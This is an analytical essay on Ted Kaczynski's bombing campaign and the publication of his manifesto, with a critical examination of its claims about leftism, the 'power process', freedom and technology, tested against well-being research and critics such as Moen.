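# Ted Kaczynski's critique of technological society and its revival among opponents of AI

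## Kaczynski, the manifesto and its sources

Theodore "Ted" Kaczynski (1942–2023) was an American mathematician who carried out a bombing campaign against scientists, business executives and others between 1978 and 1995. The press called him the Unabomber, after the FBI's code name for the case, UNABOM, which referred to its early targets, universities and airlines. He studied at Harvard and the University of Michigan. In 1967, aged 25, he joined the mathematics faculty at Berkeley as the youngest professor the university had ever hired, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2016). He resigned in 1969, and from the early 1970s he lived alone in a small cabin near Lincoln, Montana. His bombs killed three people: computer store owner Hugh Scrutton, advertising executive Thomas Mosser and timber industry lobbyist Gilbert Murray. They injured 23 others (24 by the FBI's count), several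 of them permanently. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in federal prison in June 2023, apparently by suicide.

People still discuss Kaczynski's ideas mainly because of "Industrial Society and Its Future", his 35,000-word essay of 1995, which soon became known as the Unabomber manifesto. The political theorist Sean Fleming, who has worked through Kaczynski's papers, summarizes it in five claims, which UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) quotes. First, modern technology forms a single self-perpetuating system that nobody controls. Second, human beings are badly adapted, in body and mind, to life inside it. Third, if it keeps developing, it will either destroy humanity or subordinate it completely. Fourth, since nobody can control the system, nobody can reform it, and only a revolution can avert the catastrophe. Fifth, left-wing activism is a sham rebellion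 that distracts people from all this. Three paragraphs late in the manifesto describe a society run by intelligent machines, or by the few who control them, and writers on AI have quoted these paragraphs since the late 1990s.

### How the manifesto came into print

In 1995 Kaczynski wrote to newspapers as "FC", short for Freedom Club, a group of which he was the only member. He offered to stop killing people if *The New York Times* or *The Washington Post* printed his essay within three months, and three yearly follow-ups after it. The Spokesman-Review pointed out that the offer did not necessarily cover damage to property. If the papers refused, he would send another bomb "with intent to kill". Their publishers repeated that phrase in a joint statement, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Papers Publish Unabomber's Manuscript*.

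The FBI wanted the essay published because someone who had argued with the author, or had kept his letters, might recognize him in it. Its task force had grown to more than 150 full-time staff but had learned very little from the remains of the bombs or from the lives of the victims, whom Kaczynski had picked through library research. The bureau's director, Louis Freeh, and the Attorney General, Janet Reno, agreed to publication. The editors were harder to convince because they did not want to look like helpers of the police; persuading them took three meetings, according to the Society of Former Special Agents of the FBI's *Teamwork in the UNABOMB Case*. The *Post* printed the text on September 19, 1995, as an eight-page supplement, and the two papers split the cost. Rem Rieder, who edited the *American Journalism Review*, thought this set a dangerous precedent and compared it to "turning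 over a newspaper at gunpoint", as Poynter (2015) recalls.

The manifesto's publication led to Kaczynski's identification. Thousands of people sent in names. Linda Patrik, who was married to Kaczynski's brother David, had suspected Kaczynski. David did not believe it at first, but he compared the manifesto with old family letters and found the same turns of phrase. The BBC's *'The Unabomber's ego may have led to his downfall'* (2026) describes the terrible choice he faced, since silence might cost more lives and speaking might lead to his brother's execution. He went to the FBI. A 1971 essay found in a trunk in the family home in Chicago contained many of the same ideas. Investigators used linguistic comparison and what they knew of Kaczynski's life to get a search warrant, and they arrested him at the cabin on April 3, 1996. Inside, according to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008), they found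 a live bomb ready for mailing and 40,000 handwritten journal pages.

Kaczynski admitted that he killed to gain readers. In §96 of the manifesto, which is usually cited by paragraph number, he explains that FC had to kill people to make the public pay attention, as an EBSCO reference article paraphrases him. The manifesto did gain readers, and it has since been translated into more than a dozen languages. In prison he published *Technological Slavery* (2010), which reprints the manifesto with letters and an interview, and *Anti-Tech Revolution: Why and How* (2016), which adds a general theory of how competing organizations behave.

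### Sanity and sincerity

Kaczynski wanted to air his views at trial, but his lawyers, trying to keep him alive, prepared to argue over his vehement objections that he was mentally ill. A psychiatrist who examined him provisionally diagnosed schizophrenia, and on that reading his beliefs about technology were symptoms of paranoia. Kaczynski asked to represent himself. A court-appointed psychiatrist had found him competent, but Judge Garland Burrell refused the request on the grounds that such a trial would be a "suicide forum" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2001). Kaczynski then pleaded guilty and accepted life imprisonment without parole. He later tried to withdraw his plea, arguing that it was involuntary, but lost on appeal. Judge Reinhardt dissented in *United States v. Theodore John Kaczynski*, calling him "seriously disturbed" but arguing that the majority was wrong about the right of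 self-representation.

Unlike the defence, the prosecutors described Kaczynski as a sane, calculating murderer whose ideology was a cover for hatred. Their evidence included a journal entry from April 1971 in which he called his motive "simply personal revenge" and expected to accomplish nothing by it. Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, examines the rest of the entry, where Kaczynski writes that he would like revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment" and predicts that people will deny that he acts out of hatred for what is happening to freedom. The revenge was therefore both personal and political. Fleming also argues that a grudge or an illness might explain why Kaczynski turned violent, but not why he attacked scientists and corporate executives rather than the people he had quarrelled with.

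Fleming's discussion of the diagnosis relies on two earlier writers. Michael Mello, a legal scholar who corresponded with Kaczynski at length, found the evidence of serious mental illness "surprisingly flimsy", unless one counts reclusiveness and murderous anti-technology politics as illness in themselves. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, writing in 1998, relied on the manifesto alone. He argued that its prose is calm and its argument careful, and that if a madman wrote it, Rousseau, Paine and Marx were scarcely more sane. Lucid writing is not a very good test of sanity, since people can write clearly while defending a delusion. Fleming accepts that Kaczynski was ill in some sense (he sought help for depression, anxiety and insomnia between 1988 and 1993) but sees little sign of psychosis. None of the three was a psychiatrist, and a psychiatrist who had examined Kaczynski disagreed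 with them. The diagnosis probably has to stay open, but the narrower claim that he had a worked-out ideology and that it guided his choice of victims looks secure.

In the 1971 entry, Kaczynski expects his violence to accomplish nothing, which is hard to reconcile with §96, where he says he killed to win an audience. That purpose seems to have come later, or at least to have grown.

### What is in the text, and why it begins with "leftism"

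*Industrial Society and Its Future*, by FC (1995), has 232 paragraphs. The first five state the thesis that the Industrial Revolution has been a disaster for the human race and that the system had better collapse soon, because its collapse will be more painful if it grows larger. Kaczynski then attacks the political left (§§6–32). The long psychological part (§§33–98) introduces the power process, his name for the human need to pursue and attain goals by one's own effort, and "surrogate activities", the artificial goals that people adopt when they lack real ones. It ends with his definition of freedom. He then turns to history and to why he thinks reform must fail (§§99–142). Next he looks ahead to techniques for controlling behavior and to what may become of people if the system survives (§§171–178), including a passage on intelligent machines (§§172–174). He sets out a strategy for revolution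 in §§180–206, briefly discusses which technologies could survive a collapse, and returns to the left before a short final note.

*Industrial Society and Its Future* spends 27 of its opening paragraphs on leftists, which is odd for an essay about technology. Kaczynski does this because he considers leftism one of the most widespread signs that modern society is sick (§6), and the leftist's troubles a more visible form of everyone's (§32). He uses "leftism" to mean a psychological type rather than a doctrine. He has in mind socialists, feminists, gay and disability activists, animal rights activists and "politically correct" types, but insists that not everyone in those movements fits the type (§7). He attributes two traits to this type.

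He calls one of them "feelings of inferiority", a label that also covers guilt, defeatism and self-hatred (§§10–23). He reads activists' behavior as a symptom of these feelings. He says they take offense at words for minorities and identify with groups they secretly regard as weak or defeated. In his view, they hate America and the West for being strong and successful, and their stated reasons (war, imperialism, sexism) must be pretexts, because they excuse the same faults in socialist countries.

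The other trait is "oversocialization" (§§24–32). Socialization is the process by which children learn to think and act as their society demands, and Kaczynski argues that some people learn this too well. Nobody can live up to the whole moral code. For instance, we are not supposed to hate anyone, but almost everyone sometimes does. Most people tolerate such lapses, but oversocialized people feel ashamed even of forbidden thoughts and must invent moral reasons for impulses that have nothing to do with morality. Because they cannot rebel against society's basic values, they take a principle that society already accepts, such as racial equality or nonviolence, and accuse society of violating it. Kaczynski's example is affirmative action (§29). He argues that activists who want black Americans to become executives and scientists believe they are opposing the system when they are actually fitting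 more people into it.

This is weak psychology. Kaczynski cites no studies in these paragraphs, and he frames the argument so that no evidence could count against it. He treats activists' compassion as a disguise for hostility, and anyone who lacks the two traits he describes isn't a leftist in his sense. He concedes that the account is a "thumbnail sketch" (§31). His description in §30 of oversocialized radicals, who use violence to break out of their own inhibitions and then justify it with mainstream values, could also apply to him. He justified his own violence in the name of freedom and dignity, which are mainstream values too.

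The manifesto's case against technology largely does not depend on its criticism of leftists, but the far right has reused that criticism. The University of Oslo's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* notes that Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, plagiarized the manifesto, and that the man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022 excerpted its criticism of leftists.

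### Where the ideas came from

For years commentators likened Kaczynski to the historian Lewis Mumford, the anarcho-primitivist John Zerzan, or German conservatives of the 1920s. Fleming investigated what Kaczynski had read. His evidence comes from the University of Michigan's Labadie Collection, which holds copies of the journals, notes, drafts and unpublished essays that the FBI took from the cabin, as well as prison letters from 1996 to the late 2010s. For the 2024 article he also used a second archive, opened in 2021, which a former FBI linguist had donated to Pennsylvania Western University. Kaczynski came across Mumford and Zerzan only after he had written the manifesto, so its resemblance to their work is little evidence that they influenced it.

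In a 2021 article, "The Unabomber and the origins of anti-tech radicalism", Fleming traced the manifesto mainly to three academics. Kaczynski took his picture of technology as one connected whole that escapes human direction from Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist whose book *The Technological Society* came out in 1954. Ellul was also a source for part of the idea that people are maladapted to technology and part of Kaczynski's criticism of leftism, although Ellul was himself on the left and counted Marx among his main influences. Kaczynski's surrogate activities come from what the British zoologist Desmond Morris called "survival-substitute activities", the things that animals and people find to do once staying alive no longer takes up their energy. The power process combines Morris's related idea of the "Stimulus Struggle" with the American psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned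 helplessness, the state in which an animal or person stops trying after finding that their efforts are useless. Fleming also identifies two lesser influences. Oversocialization appears to come from the biologist René Dubos, and the concept of wildness from the environmental historian Roderick Nash.

Kaczynski drew on Ellul's ideas and wrote to him, but Ellul never became an anti-technology radical, as Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023) points out.

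Nash is the only environmentalist among these sources, which bears on whether Kaczynski was an "ecoterrorist", a question Fleming takes up in the 2024 article. Some critics had dismissed the manifesto's environmental passages as a way to attract recruits. Fleming thinks they were sincere, because Kaczynski was already complaining about the management of wilderness in a letter of February 1969. But Kaczynski used "wild nature" to mean whatever functions outside human control, including human nature. He preferred abandoned, logged-over land to a national park, because a park has rules and supervisors. He first heard of Earth First!, the best-known radical environmental group of his time, in about 1987, almost a decade after he began sending bombs. He had written to Friends of the Earth in the 1970s, but only in the hope of meeting people who shared his hatred of technology.

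Related labels don't fit Kaczynski much better. He saw nature as a violent struggle for survival, while radical environmentalists tend to see it as a web of cooperation. He called himself an anarchist in 1995 but later regretted it as "a big, big mistake", and he did not value equality as a goal, though it is central to anarchism. He rejected the eco-fascists' racial politics, and in a 2020 essay he classed eco-fascism as a branch of leftism, a word he was by then using for more or less any cause that competed with his own.

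Fleming's verdict that the motive was anti-technological and not environmentalist is debatable. It depends largely on how one defines environmentalism, and Kaczynski, whose stated ideal is wild nature, is at least a borderline case. Fleming does allow for a distant kinship. His best evidence is §139, where Kaczynski grants that a rational, comprehensive plan might one day solve environmental problems. Kaczynski would have wanted to destroy the system even then, because his main complaint, which drew on zoology and psychology, was about what it does to people.

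## The power process: why he thought an easy life harms people

Kaczynski believed that people need to struggle for things that matter to them, and that modern life has made most such struggles either trivial or hopeless. He called this kind of struggle the power process, and he used people's need for it to explain modern unhappiness and to define freedom.

### Goal, effort, attainment, autonomy

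Kaczynski's power process has four elements (§33). A person needs a goal, has to make an effort to reach it, and has to succeed at least some of the time. Most people also need autonomy, which means acting on their own initiative and under their own control. People can go through the power process together, as when half a dozen of them discuss a goal and jointly reach it, but not by carrying out rigid orders (§42). People without goals become bored, and those who keep failing to reach theirs become defeatist or depressed (§36). Kaczynski thinks the need for the power process is probably biological, although he allows that some people seem to want little autonomy (§43).

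The name is slightly misleading, because having power does not satisfy the need. Kaczynski imagines a man who can get anything by wishing for it (§34). The man enjoys himself at first, then grows bored and demoralized because nothing he wants takes any effort. The power that matters to Kaczynski is power over the circumstances of one's own life, not over other people (§94). He also thinks pleasure is no substitute for the power process. He lists "insatiable hedonism" among the symptoms of deprivation (§44), arguing that people sliding toward depression use pleasure as an antidote. Nor does he think permission is enough. He says modern society lets people choose their religion and their sexual partners because the system can function whatever they choose, while it regulates more and more of what is important (§72).

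### How industry empties the middle

Kaczynski sorts human drives into three groups: those people can satisfy with hardly any effort, those they can satisfy only with serious effort, and those they cannot satisfy however hard they try (§59). He claims that only the second group serves the power process, and that industrial society pushes natural drives out of it and into the other two.

Kaczynski argued that modern society makes food and shelter too easy to get. A hunter-gatherer had to work hard for them, whereas an employee gets them by turning up and obeying (§§40, 61). Security becomes impossible to achieve through one's own effort, because it depends on how strangers run a nuclear plant, how much pesticide gets into food, and what some executive decides about jobs (§67). Sex, love and status still take effort, but for most people not enough to satisfy the need for the power process (§62).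 Advertisers then fill the gap by creating wants that earlier generations never had, and people work hard to afford them (§63). Machines that did all the necessary work would leave people with even fewer goals that are achievable but take serious effort.

This account leaves out the poor, as Kaczynski admits in a note. The omission is large, since anyone who struggles to pay the rent is already making a serious effort for shelter. In his twelfth note, he says that purposelessness had become less of a problem over the previous 15 years or so, because people felt less secure and the need for security gave them a goal. He does not count this as an improvement because, he says, people depend on the system for their security instead of having it in their own hands. He therefore objects less to ease than to lack of control, and a hard life under an employer's orders would not satisfy him either.

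Kaczynski considers other explanations of modern unhappiness, such as crowding, rapid change and the breakdown of communities, but offers the 19th-century American frontier as a counterexample (§§55–57). Many families there lived miles from any neighbor, and a man born in a log cabin might end up working a regular job in an orderly town, yet Kaczynski says the society was optimistic. He argues that pioneers made these changes themselves, while modern people have change imposed on them. The comparison is clever, but his evidence is an impression of the national mood. He also leaves out the Native Americans, on whom the pioneers imposed a great deal of change.

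### Surrogate activities

Kaczynski argues that people who don't have to work hard for necessities usually turn to surrogate activities, which they pursue mainly for the fulfillment. He offers a rule of thumb for recognizing them (§39). Suppose someone who devotes much time and energy to a goal had to spend most of that time and energy on biological needs instead, through work that used body and mind in varied and interesting ways. If they would not feel seriously deprived because they had not attained the original goal, their pursuit of it is a surrogate activity.

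His example is the Japanese emperor Hirohito, who became a distinguished marine biologist. Kaczynski argues that if Hirohito had needed to earn his living through interesting work outside science, he would not have felt deprived without knowing the anatomy of sea creatures. Love is different, he says, because most people would miss it however full their days were. He counts science, sport, art, corporate careers and much political activism as largely surrogate activities, though seldom purely so (§40).

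The test gives different answers for different parents. Many would feel deprived without children, and Kaczynski himself treats raising a family as a natural stage of life (§75). But some would have been content without children if their lives had been absorbing in other ways. By his rule, raising a child is a real goal for the first kind of parent and a surrogate activity for the second, even if they do the same work and love their children equally. The same applies to scientists researching a disease. A scientist whose daughter has the disease would want a cure however absorbing the rest of her life was, while her colleague might have been just as happy selling insurance, the alternative career Kaczynski imagines for a chemist (§87). Any treatment they found together would work equally well whatever their motives.

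The test may reveal something about a person's motives, but it cannot show whether a goal is worth pursuing. Yet Kaczynski moves from the claim that scientists work for fulfillment to the conclusion that science "marches on blindly", without regard to human welfare (§92). This does not follow, because a chemist who cares only about solving the problem may still be working on a vaccine. He names archaeology and comparative linguistics as examples of research with no conceivable relation to welfare (§88). In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2019) finds these examples interesting because archaeologists study the kind of society that Kaczynski wanted to restore, and the analysis of his language helped to convict him.

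Kaczynski also argues that surrogate activities satisfy people less than real goals do, because people who pursue them are never at rest: the rich man wants more money and the scientist moves on to the next problem (§41). But the same is true of real goals, since a hunter is hungry again the next day. Lagarde (2022), in *What is to blame for our suffering?*, notes that Desmond Morris, from whom Kaczynski took much of this idea, preferred art and science to the struggle for survival, and adds that what people find purposeful is ultimately subjective. Kaczynski's own life is an awkward case, since he gave up a professor's salary and hunted rabbits for food in Montana at least partly because living that way satisfied him. His test cannot classify this as a surrogate activity, because it compares other activities with the kind of life he had chosen.

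### A definition of freedom that comfort cannot meet

Kaczynski defines freedom as the opportunity to go through the power process with real goals and without interference, manipulation or supervision, especially from large organizations (§94). In his view, free people control the life-and-death matters of food, clothing, shelter and defense, alone or in a small group. He thinks nobody is free while someone else has power over them, however kindly and tolerantly that person uses it.

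By this definition, even the citizens of a comfortable, well-governed country with fair courts, a free press, good hospitals and full shops are unfree, because they depend for food and safety on farmers, regulators and police officers they will never meet. More rights would not change that, and more generous welfare would make them more dependent. The government could not free them by giving them chances to struggle, either, because Kaczynski says that people whose opportunities come from the system are still on its leash (§76). He compares modern people to a chess player advised by a grandmaster. Each suggestion helps the player, but if the grandmaster suggests every good move, there is no point in playing.

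The chess analogy is a good one, but if freedom means this, industrial society is unfree by definition. Kaczynski would have to show that this kind of freedom matters more than other kinds, such as freedom from arrest or hunger. His definition also condemns some of the societies he admires, because a girl whose family forces her to marry has very little control over her life, even though she lives in a small group.

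His historical evidence is uneven. Kaczynski says one gets the impression that Native American monarchies in New England and dictatorships in Renaissance Italy allowed more personal freedom than modern society does, partly because their rulers had no organized police or surveillance cameras (§95). His note on Massachusetts, which quotes the historian Roger Lane, is stronger. In 1835 the state was 81 percent rural, and its farmers, artisans and teamsters were used to setting their own schedules. By 1900 about 76 percent of its people lived in towns and cities, and factory workers, who had to obey the clock and the foreman, had less control over their daily lives. Kaczynski infers that technology and the economy determine freedom more than the form of government does. Waterschoot and Ryan (2026) offer him limited support on a related question, noting that democracy may do less for well-being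 in poorer countries, where effective government and basic resources may matter more. But industry is good at supplying basic resources, so this point also weakens his case against industrial society.

### Is the need real?

Kaczynski's argument about misery has three premises:

1. Human beings need the power process, and most of them need autonomy in it.
2. Industrial society prevents most people from meeting this need.
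3. The unmet need is the most important cause of the boredom, depression, anxiety and other troubles that he sees throughout modern life.

He rests the first premise mostly on common sense and historical anecdote. Psychologists have tested a similar idea in self-determination theory, which holds that everyone needs autonomy, competence (the sense of being effective) and relatedness (connection with other people). *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being* (Martela and Ryan, 2023) lists criteria for a psychological need. Among other things, meeting the need should directly improve well-being, frustrating it should directly cause distress, and meeting it over time should help people function better.

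There is a good deal of evidence of the first two kinds. Martela, Lehmus-Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Needs and Well-Being Across Europe*, analyzed survey answers from 48,550 people in 27 countries. In every country, people whose three needs were better satisfied reported more happiness, life satisfaction and meaning, and they tended to have fewer symptoms of depression. A smaller study of 1,051 people with an average age of 20, in China, Belgium, the United States and Peru, found equivalent links in all four countries, according to *Psychometric properties of the Arabic version of the Basic Psychological Needs Satisfaction-Frustration Scale*. These are correlations, and being cheerful may simply make people feel more autonomous. Researchers also dispute whether autonomy matters everywhere. Tang, Wang and Guerrien (2021), in *The Contribution of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction to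 Psychological Well-Being*, report that some cross-cultural researchers doubt it benefits people equally in Eastern and Western societies. *Two Generations of Mother-Child Relationships* cites a comparison of American and Ghanaian adolescents that left the benefits of autonomy in collectivist cultures unclear.

The larger difficulty for Kaczynski is that he and self-determination theory define autonomy differently. He means actual control by an individual or a small group. In self-determination theory, as Waterschoot and Ryan explain, autonomy is the experience of volition and authenticity, which an employee who believes in the work can have while following someone else's plan. The surveys support the claim that people need that experience, but they don't show that people must secure their own food and shelter to have it.

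An experiment in Bangladesh comes closer to testing the value of effort. Rohingya refugees there cannot legally work, and many have nothing to do. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues randomly assigned 745 refugees aged 18 to 45 to a paid surveying task, cash of equal value, or a comparison group. The work improved psychological well-being, mainly among men, but the cash did not, even though each weekly payment was more than twice recipients' initial savings. Sixty-six percent of the workers were willing to keep working without pay.

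This result is the best evidence for Kaczynski's claim that people need something to do as well as enough to live on. But it also counts against him, because the job helped even though the researchers designed it and handed it out. Kaczynski considered such opportunities worthless because they come from outside (§76). The result may not apply to a bored office worker in a rich country, since the refugees had unusually little to do and the job may have helped by giving them company or a routine.

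Kaczynski supports the second premise with little more than his own judgment that most people remain unfulfilled (§85). He concedes that many people seem contented, but he offers explanations for them all (§§77–84). Some, he says, have a weak drive for power. Others crave status, are absorbed in a surrogate activity, or take vicarious satisfaction in the victories of a movement or a country, as he thinks many Americans did in the 1989 invasion of Panama. Each explanation probably fits some people, but together they make the premise very hard to refute, because any satisfied person can be counted as an exception.

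### Well-being without industry

If the third premise is right, people who live outside industrial society should be noticeably better off mentally. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest test. It draws on interviews with 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries who live mainly by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. Most sites had estimated incomes below $1,000 per person a year. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10. Four sites averaged above 8, as high as the richest countries, and the lowest averaged 5.1.

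In the Gallup World Poll, by contrast, no country with a national income below $4,500 per person averaged more than 5.5. Galbraith and colleagues warn that their own question, which is worded differently from Gallup's, tends to produce higher scores, by about a full point in the most recent comparison. Subtracting a point would still leave these communities at 5.8. However, the researchers chose the sites for a study of climate change, so the communities are not a random sample, and few resemble the nomadic hunter-gatherers Kaczynski had in mind.

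So people can be highly satisfied without industrial wealth, which counts against the view that pre-industrial life must have been wretched. But people in the richest countries are highly satisfied too, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry makes most people miserable. The features of each village explained far more of the variation in satisfaction than household wealth did, and Galbraith and colleagues suggest social support, trust and contact with nature as likely reasons. Life satisfaction is also not the same as freedom from depression or anxiety. A fair test of Kaczynski's claim would compare rates of those conditions in the two kinds of society, but these interviews did not measure them.

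*Happy just because*, however, found life satisfaction only slightly above neutral among 474 adults from the Tsimane' of Bolivia, the Baka of Cameroon and the Punan of Borneo. People mostly gave reasons when they were dissatisfied, and they mentioned health most often.

Kaczynski did not think that life before industry was idyllic. In *The Truth About Primitive Life* (2008), he attacks the anarcho-primitivists, who reject all civilization, for inventing a Garden of Eden. They often cited an estimate that the San of the Dobe region in southern Africa worked about 15 hours a week. Kaczynski points out that this figure covered only hunting and foraging, and that cooking, gathering firewood and other chores brought the total to more than 40. He estimates that Siriono men in Bolivia worked well over 60 hours a week. He also reports that malaria, dysentery and hookworm were common among the Siriono,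 and that breech births among the Mbuti of central Africa usually killed both mother and child.

Kaczynski is just as blunt about violence, describing forced marriages of young girls among the Dobe San, wife-beating among the Mbuti, and Aboriginal Australian men who clubbed or speared wives who ran away. He cites deadly raids in the Andaman Islands and frequent killings among one group of Inuit, but also notes that the Siriono almost never murdered one another. He took these cases from older ethnographies he could get in prison. The cases show that such violence happened but not how often, so they can't establish whether these societies were more or less violent than modern ones.

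Even so, Kaczynski preferred the hunter-gatherer's way of life. He argues that the work was skilled, had an obvious purpose and involved no boss, and that hunter-gatherers suffered less from stress, anxiety and depression. He also thinks boredom is largely a product of civilization, but admits that he cannot prove it and is relying on his own years outside the system. Darren Allen, in *The Woods*, observes that much of the essay celebrates primitive life. In one of the essay's examples, though, people who knew both ways of living tended to choose the easier one. The Mbuti lived beside farming villages, and Mbuti women often married into the villages, but village women hardly ever joined the Mbuti because they found life in the forest too hard. Most children of the mixed marriages stayed in the villages for the comfort.

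### Moen's objection: technology cannot win

Moen thinks the deepest problem is in Kaczynski's ethics. He notices that Kaczynski counts the harms of technology but hardly ever its benefits, although average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since the late 18th century, thanks to advances such as vaccines, antibiotics, sewers and artificial fertilizer. Kaczynski mentions longer lives in his opening paragraph but never weighs them against the harms. Moen suspects that longer lives have little or no value by Kaczynski's standards.

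His main evidence is a passage on security (§§68–69). Kaczynski concedes there that "primitive man" was powerless against disease, but says he could accept the risk stoically, as part of the nature of things. He argues that modern people cannot be stoical about pollution or nuclear accidents, because other people impose these threats on them. Moen asks why stoicism should work in one case but not the other. Fault matters for assigning blame, but Kaczynski is comparing how well people live, and for that purpose two equally hopeless situations should count as equally bad.

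Moen finds the same double standard throughout. Kaczynski worries that a power plant may fail but not that the rains may fail. He objects to oppression by bureaucracies and to tedious office work but overlooks oppressive tribes and tedious work before industry. Moen concludes that industrial society "simply cannot win", because Kaczynski judges it by standards that are biased against it from the start and that he never defends. Moen challenges Kaczynski's sympathizers to defend those standards or to reach the same conclusions without them.

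One of Moen's examples is unfair. He says that Kaczynski dismisses the legal freedom to live in the wild because society grants it. But Kaczynski's answer to that point is that very little wild country is left (§73). His remark about society destroying the value of an opportunity comes three paragraphs later and concerns proposals to provide people with the power process (§76). That remark still supports Moen's general complaint, since it rules out any remedy society might offer.

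A defender could reply that the double standard is a claim about psychology. Kaczynski says that people feel "frustrated, humiliated and angry" when others impose a danger on them (§69), and such feelings do make a life worse. This is plausible, since most of us would rather trip over a root than have someone push us. It also partly answers Moen's question about stoicism. But many of the dangers in small-scale societies were also man-made, including the raids and forced marriages that Kaczynski himself mentions. And if people in such societies mention health most when they explain how satisfied they are, they do not seem to take illness very stoically. Resentment would also have to make life much worse to outweigh the deaths that medicine prevents.

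The other reply is to defend the unequal standards by arguing that a life people control themselves is better than a longer, more comfortable one controlled by others. Kaczynski takes this position in §86, where he says he would oppose industrial society even if most people in it were well satisfied, because he considers it demeaning to live on surrogate activities. The view is coherent, and no survey could refute it. But taking it means giving up the claim that industry is bad because it makes people miserable, and contented people have no reason to agree with it unless they already value self-reliance as highly as he did.

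## Why he thought technology cannot be reformed piece by piece

Kaczynski spends about forty paragraphs (§§99–139) arguing that society cannot solve the problem by keeping the technologies that help people, restricting the ones that take control away from them, and judging each new one as it arrives. That would be the obvious policy for someone who valued self-reliance as highly as he did but still wanted to keep hospitals. Kaczynski starts with general claims about how societies change, then makes better arguments about technology itself.

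### Five principles of history

Kaczynski treats history as a mixture of unpredictable events and long-term trends, and he offers five principles about the trends (§§99–107):

1. A small change that affects a long-term trend almost always wears off. Reformers clean up a corrupt government, for example, but sooner or later they relax and the corruption creeps back.
2. A change large enough to alter a trend permanently will alter the whole society, because all its parts are interrelated.
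3. Nobody can predict the consequences of such a large change, unless other societies have already been through the same one.
4. Nobody can design a new kind of society on paper and expect it to work as planned.
5. People do not consciously and rationally choose the form of their society. It develops through a social evolution that they don't control.

He calls only the first principle "almost a tautology" (§101), because a trend that small changes could divert would wander at random and so would not be a trend. He gives no separate argument for the second. He derives the third and fourth from the complexity of human societies and says that the fifth follows from the other four. He describes all five as rules of thumb with exceptions (§110).

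Kaczynski argued that technology had strengthened the system at the expense of individual freedom since at least the Industrial Revolution (§111). By his principles, a small reform in favor of freedom would run against that trend and wear off. A large one would change all of society in ways nobody could foresee, so people would be afraid to start it, or would undo it once the disruption became obvious.

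The near-tautology shows only that stable trends are stable, not which trends those are, so Kaczynski still needs history to show that the loss of freedom is one of them. He can also explain any small reform that lasts by saying that it pushed society the way it was already going (§100). Because that explanation fits every such reform, it needs independent evidence in each case. He explains the American Revolution this way (§109), and there he has some independent evidence, since Britain and its other mainly British-settled colonies ended up with similar democracies.

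Smoking in the United States is a counterexample to the first two principles. Cigarette use rose through the first half of the twentieth century, and by the mid-1960s more than 40 percent of adults smoked. Piecemeal warnings, taxes and local bans helped bring the figure down to about 11 percent by 2023 without remaking American society. One counterexample doesn't refute a rule of thumb, but rules of thumb can support only the cautious conclusion of §113, that a reform reconciling freedom with technology is "highly improbable", and not the opening claim that there is "no way" of reforming the system (§2).

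### Medicine needs chemistry

Kaczynski's first argument about technology itself is that its parts depend on one another, so people can't discard the bad ones and keep the good (§121). He points out that progress in medicine requires progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, as well as expensive equipment that only a rich, technologically advanced society can supply.

Modern medicine does depend on industry, but the dependence mostly runs one way. A hospital needs a chemical industry, while a chemical industry does not need every product that chemists know how to make. Kaczynski's argument therefore works against someone who hopes to abolish industry and keep antibiotics and scanners, but not against someone who wants to ban a particular pesticide.

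Kaczynski adds that medicine would cause trouble even by itself (§122). If doctors could cure diabetes, he argues, people with a genetic tendency to it would survive and have children as often as anyone else. The genes would spread, and society would eventually need eugenics or genetic engineering. But any such effect would take many generations, and doctors could go on treating the disease in the meantime.

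### How the car stopped being optional

The best of Kaczynski's four arguments is that a new device may be optional at first but later become necessary. His example is the car (§127).

Before cars, a person on foot could go anywhere at any pace, with no traffic rules to obey. The first cars took nothing away from walkers and gave their owners speed and range. As cars became numerous, governments had to regulate them with licenses, tests, registration and insurance. Meanwhile, cities spread out because people who could drive no longer needed to live near their work or the shops. Eventually most people lived too far from both to walk, so they had to drive or take public transport, which in Kaczynski's view gives them even less control over their movements than driving does. Those who still walked had to wait at traffic lights designed mainly for drivers.

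In Kaczynski's example, nobody has to buy a car. Each buyer makes a sensible decision, but together the buyers change the place where everyone lives, including people who never wanted a car. Those people can still refuse to buy one, but living without a car is much harder after the corner shop has closed.

Still, cars do not produce the same result everywhere. A resident of central Amsterdam or Tokyo can manage without one far more easily than a resident of suburban Houston, although all three cities have had cars for a century. Planning rules, parking and investment in railways account for much of the difference, and voters and officials can change those. Kaczynski is careful to say only that a new technology "does not necessarily" remain optional. The car shows that people can lose a choice without anyone deciding to remove it, which is a problem for judging each invention separately, but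 it doesn't show that they can never get the choice back.

### Good steps, bad total

Kaczynski argues that each new technology looks desirable by itself, but that together they have put the average person's fate in the hands of politicians, executives and distant technicians (§128). He says resisting the telephone would have been absurd because it had many advantages and no disadvantages. He expects the same to happen with genetics. Few people will object to a technique that removes a hereditary disease, but enough such improvements would turn the human being into "an engineered product".

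Kaczynski argues that inventions can each seem good and still do harm in total. If each invention did more good than harm, counting everyone it affected, and the effects simply added up, the total would have to be good. His argument therefore requires one of those conditions to fail, and he gives an example of each failure. Buying a car can be good for the buyer and bad overall, because some of the harm falls on other people. In his chess analogy, each further suggestion from the grandmaster does more harm than the one before. Either can happen with real technologies. Whether they have happened on the scale he describes depends on how much weight one gives to autonomy, and Kaczynski gives it nearly all the weight.

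He illustrates the process with a story about two neighbors who start with equal amounts of land, although one is stronger (§125). The strong man demands a piece of the weak man's land. When the weak man refuses, the strong one proposes a compromise and takes half of what he asked for. Some time later he makes another demand, and they compromise again, until he owns everything. The strong man is technology and the weak man is freedom. Each compromise looks moderate compared with the latest demand, but nobody measures it against what the weak man had at the beginning. (Kaczynski later adds that if the strong man falls ill, the weak one should kill him, which is part of his argument for revolution.)

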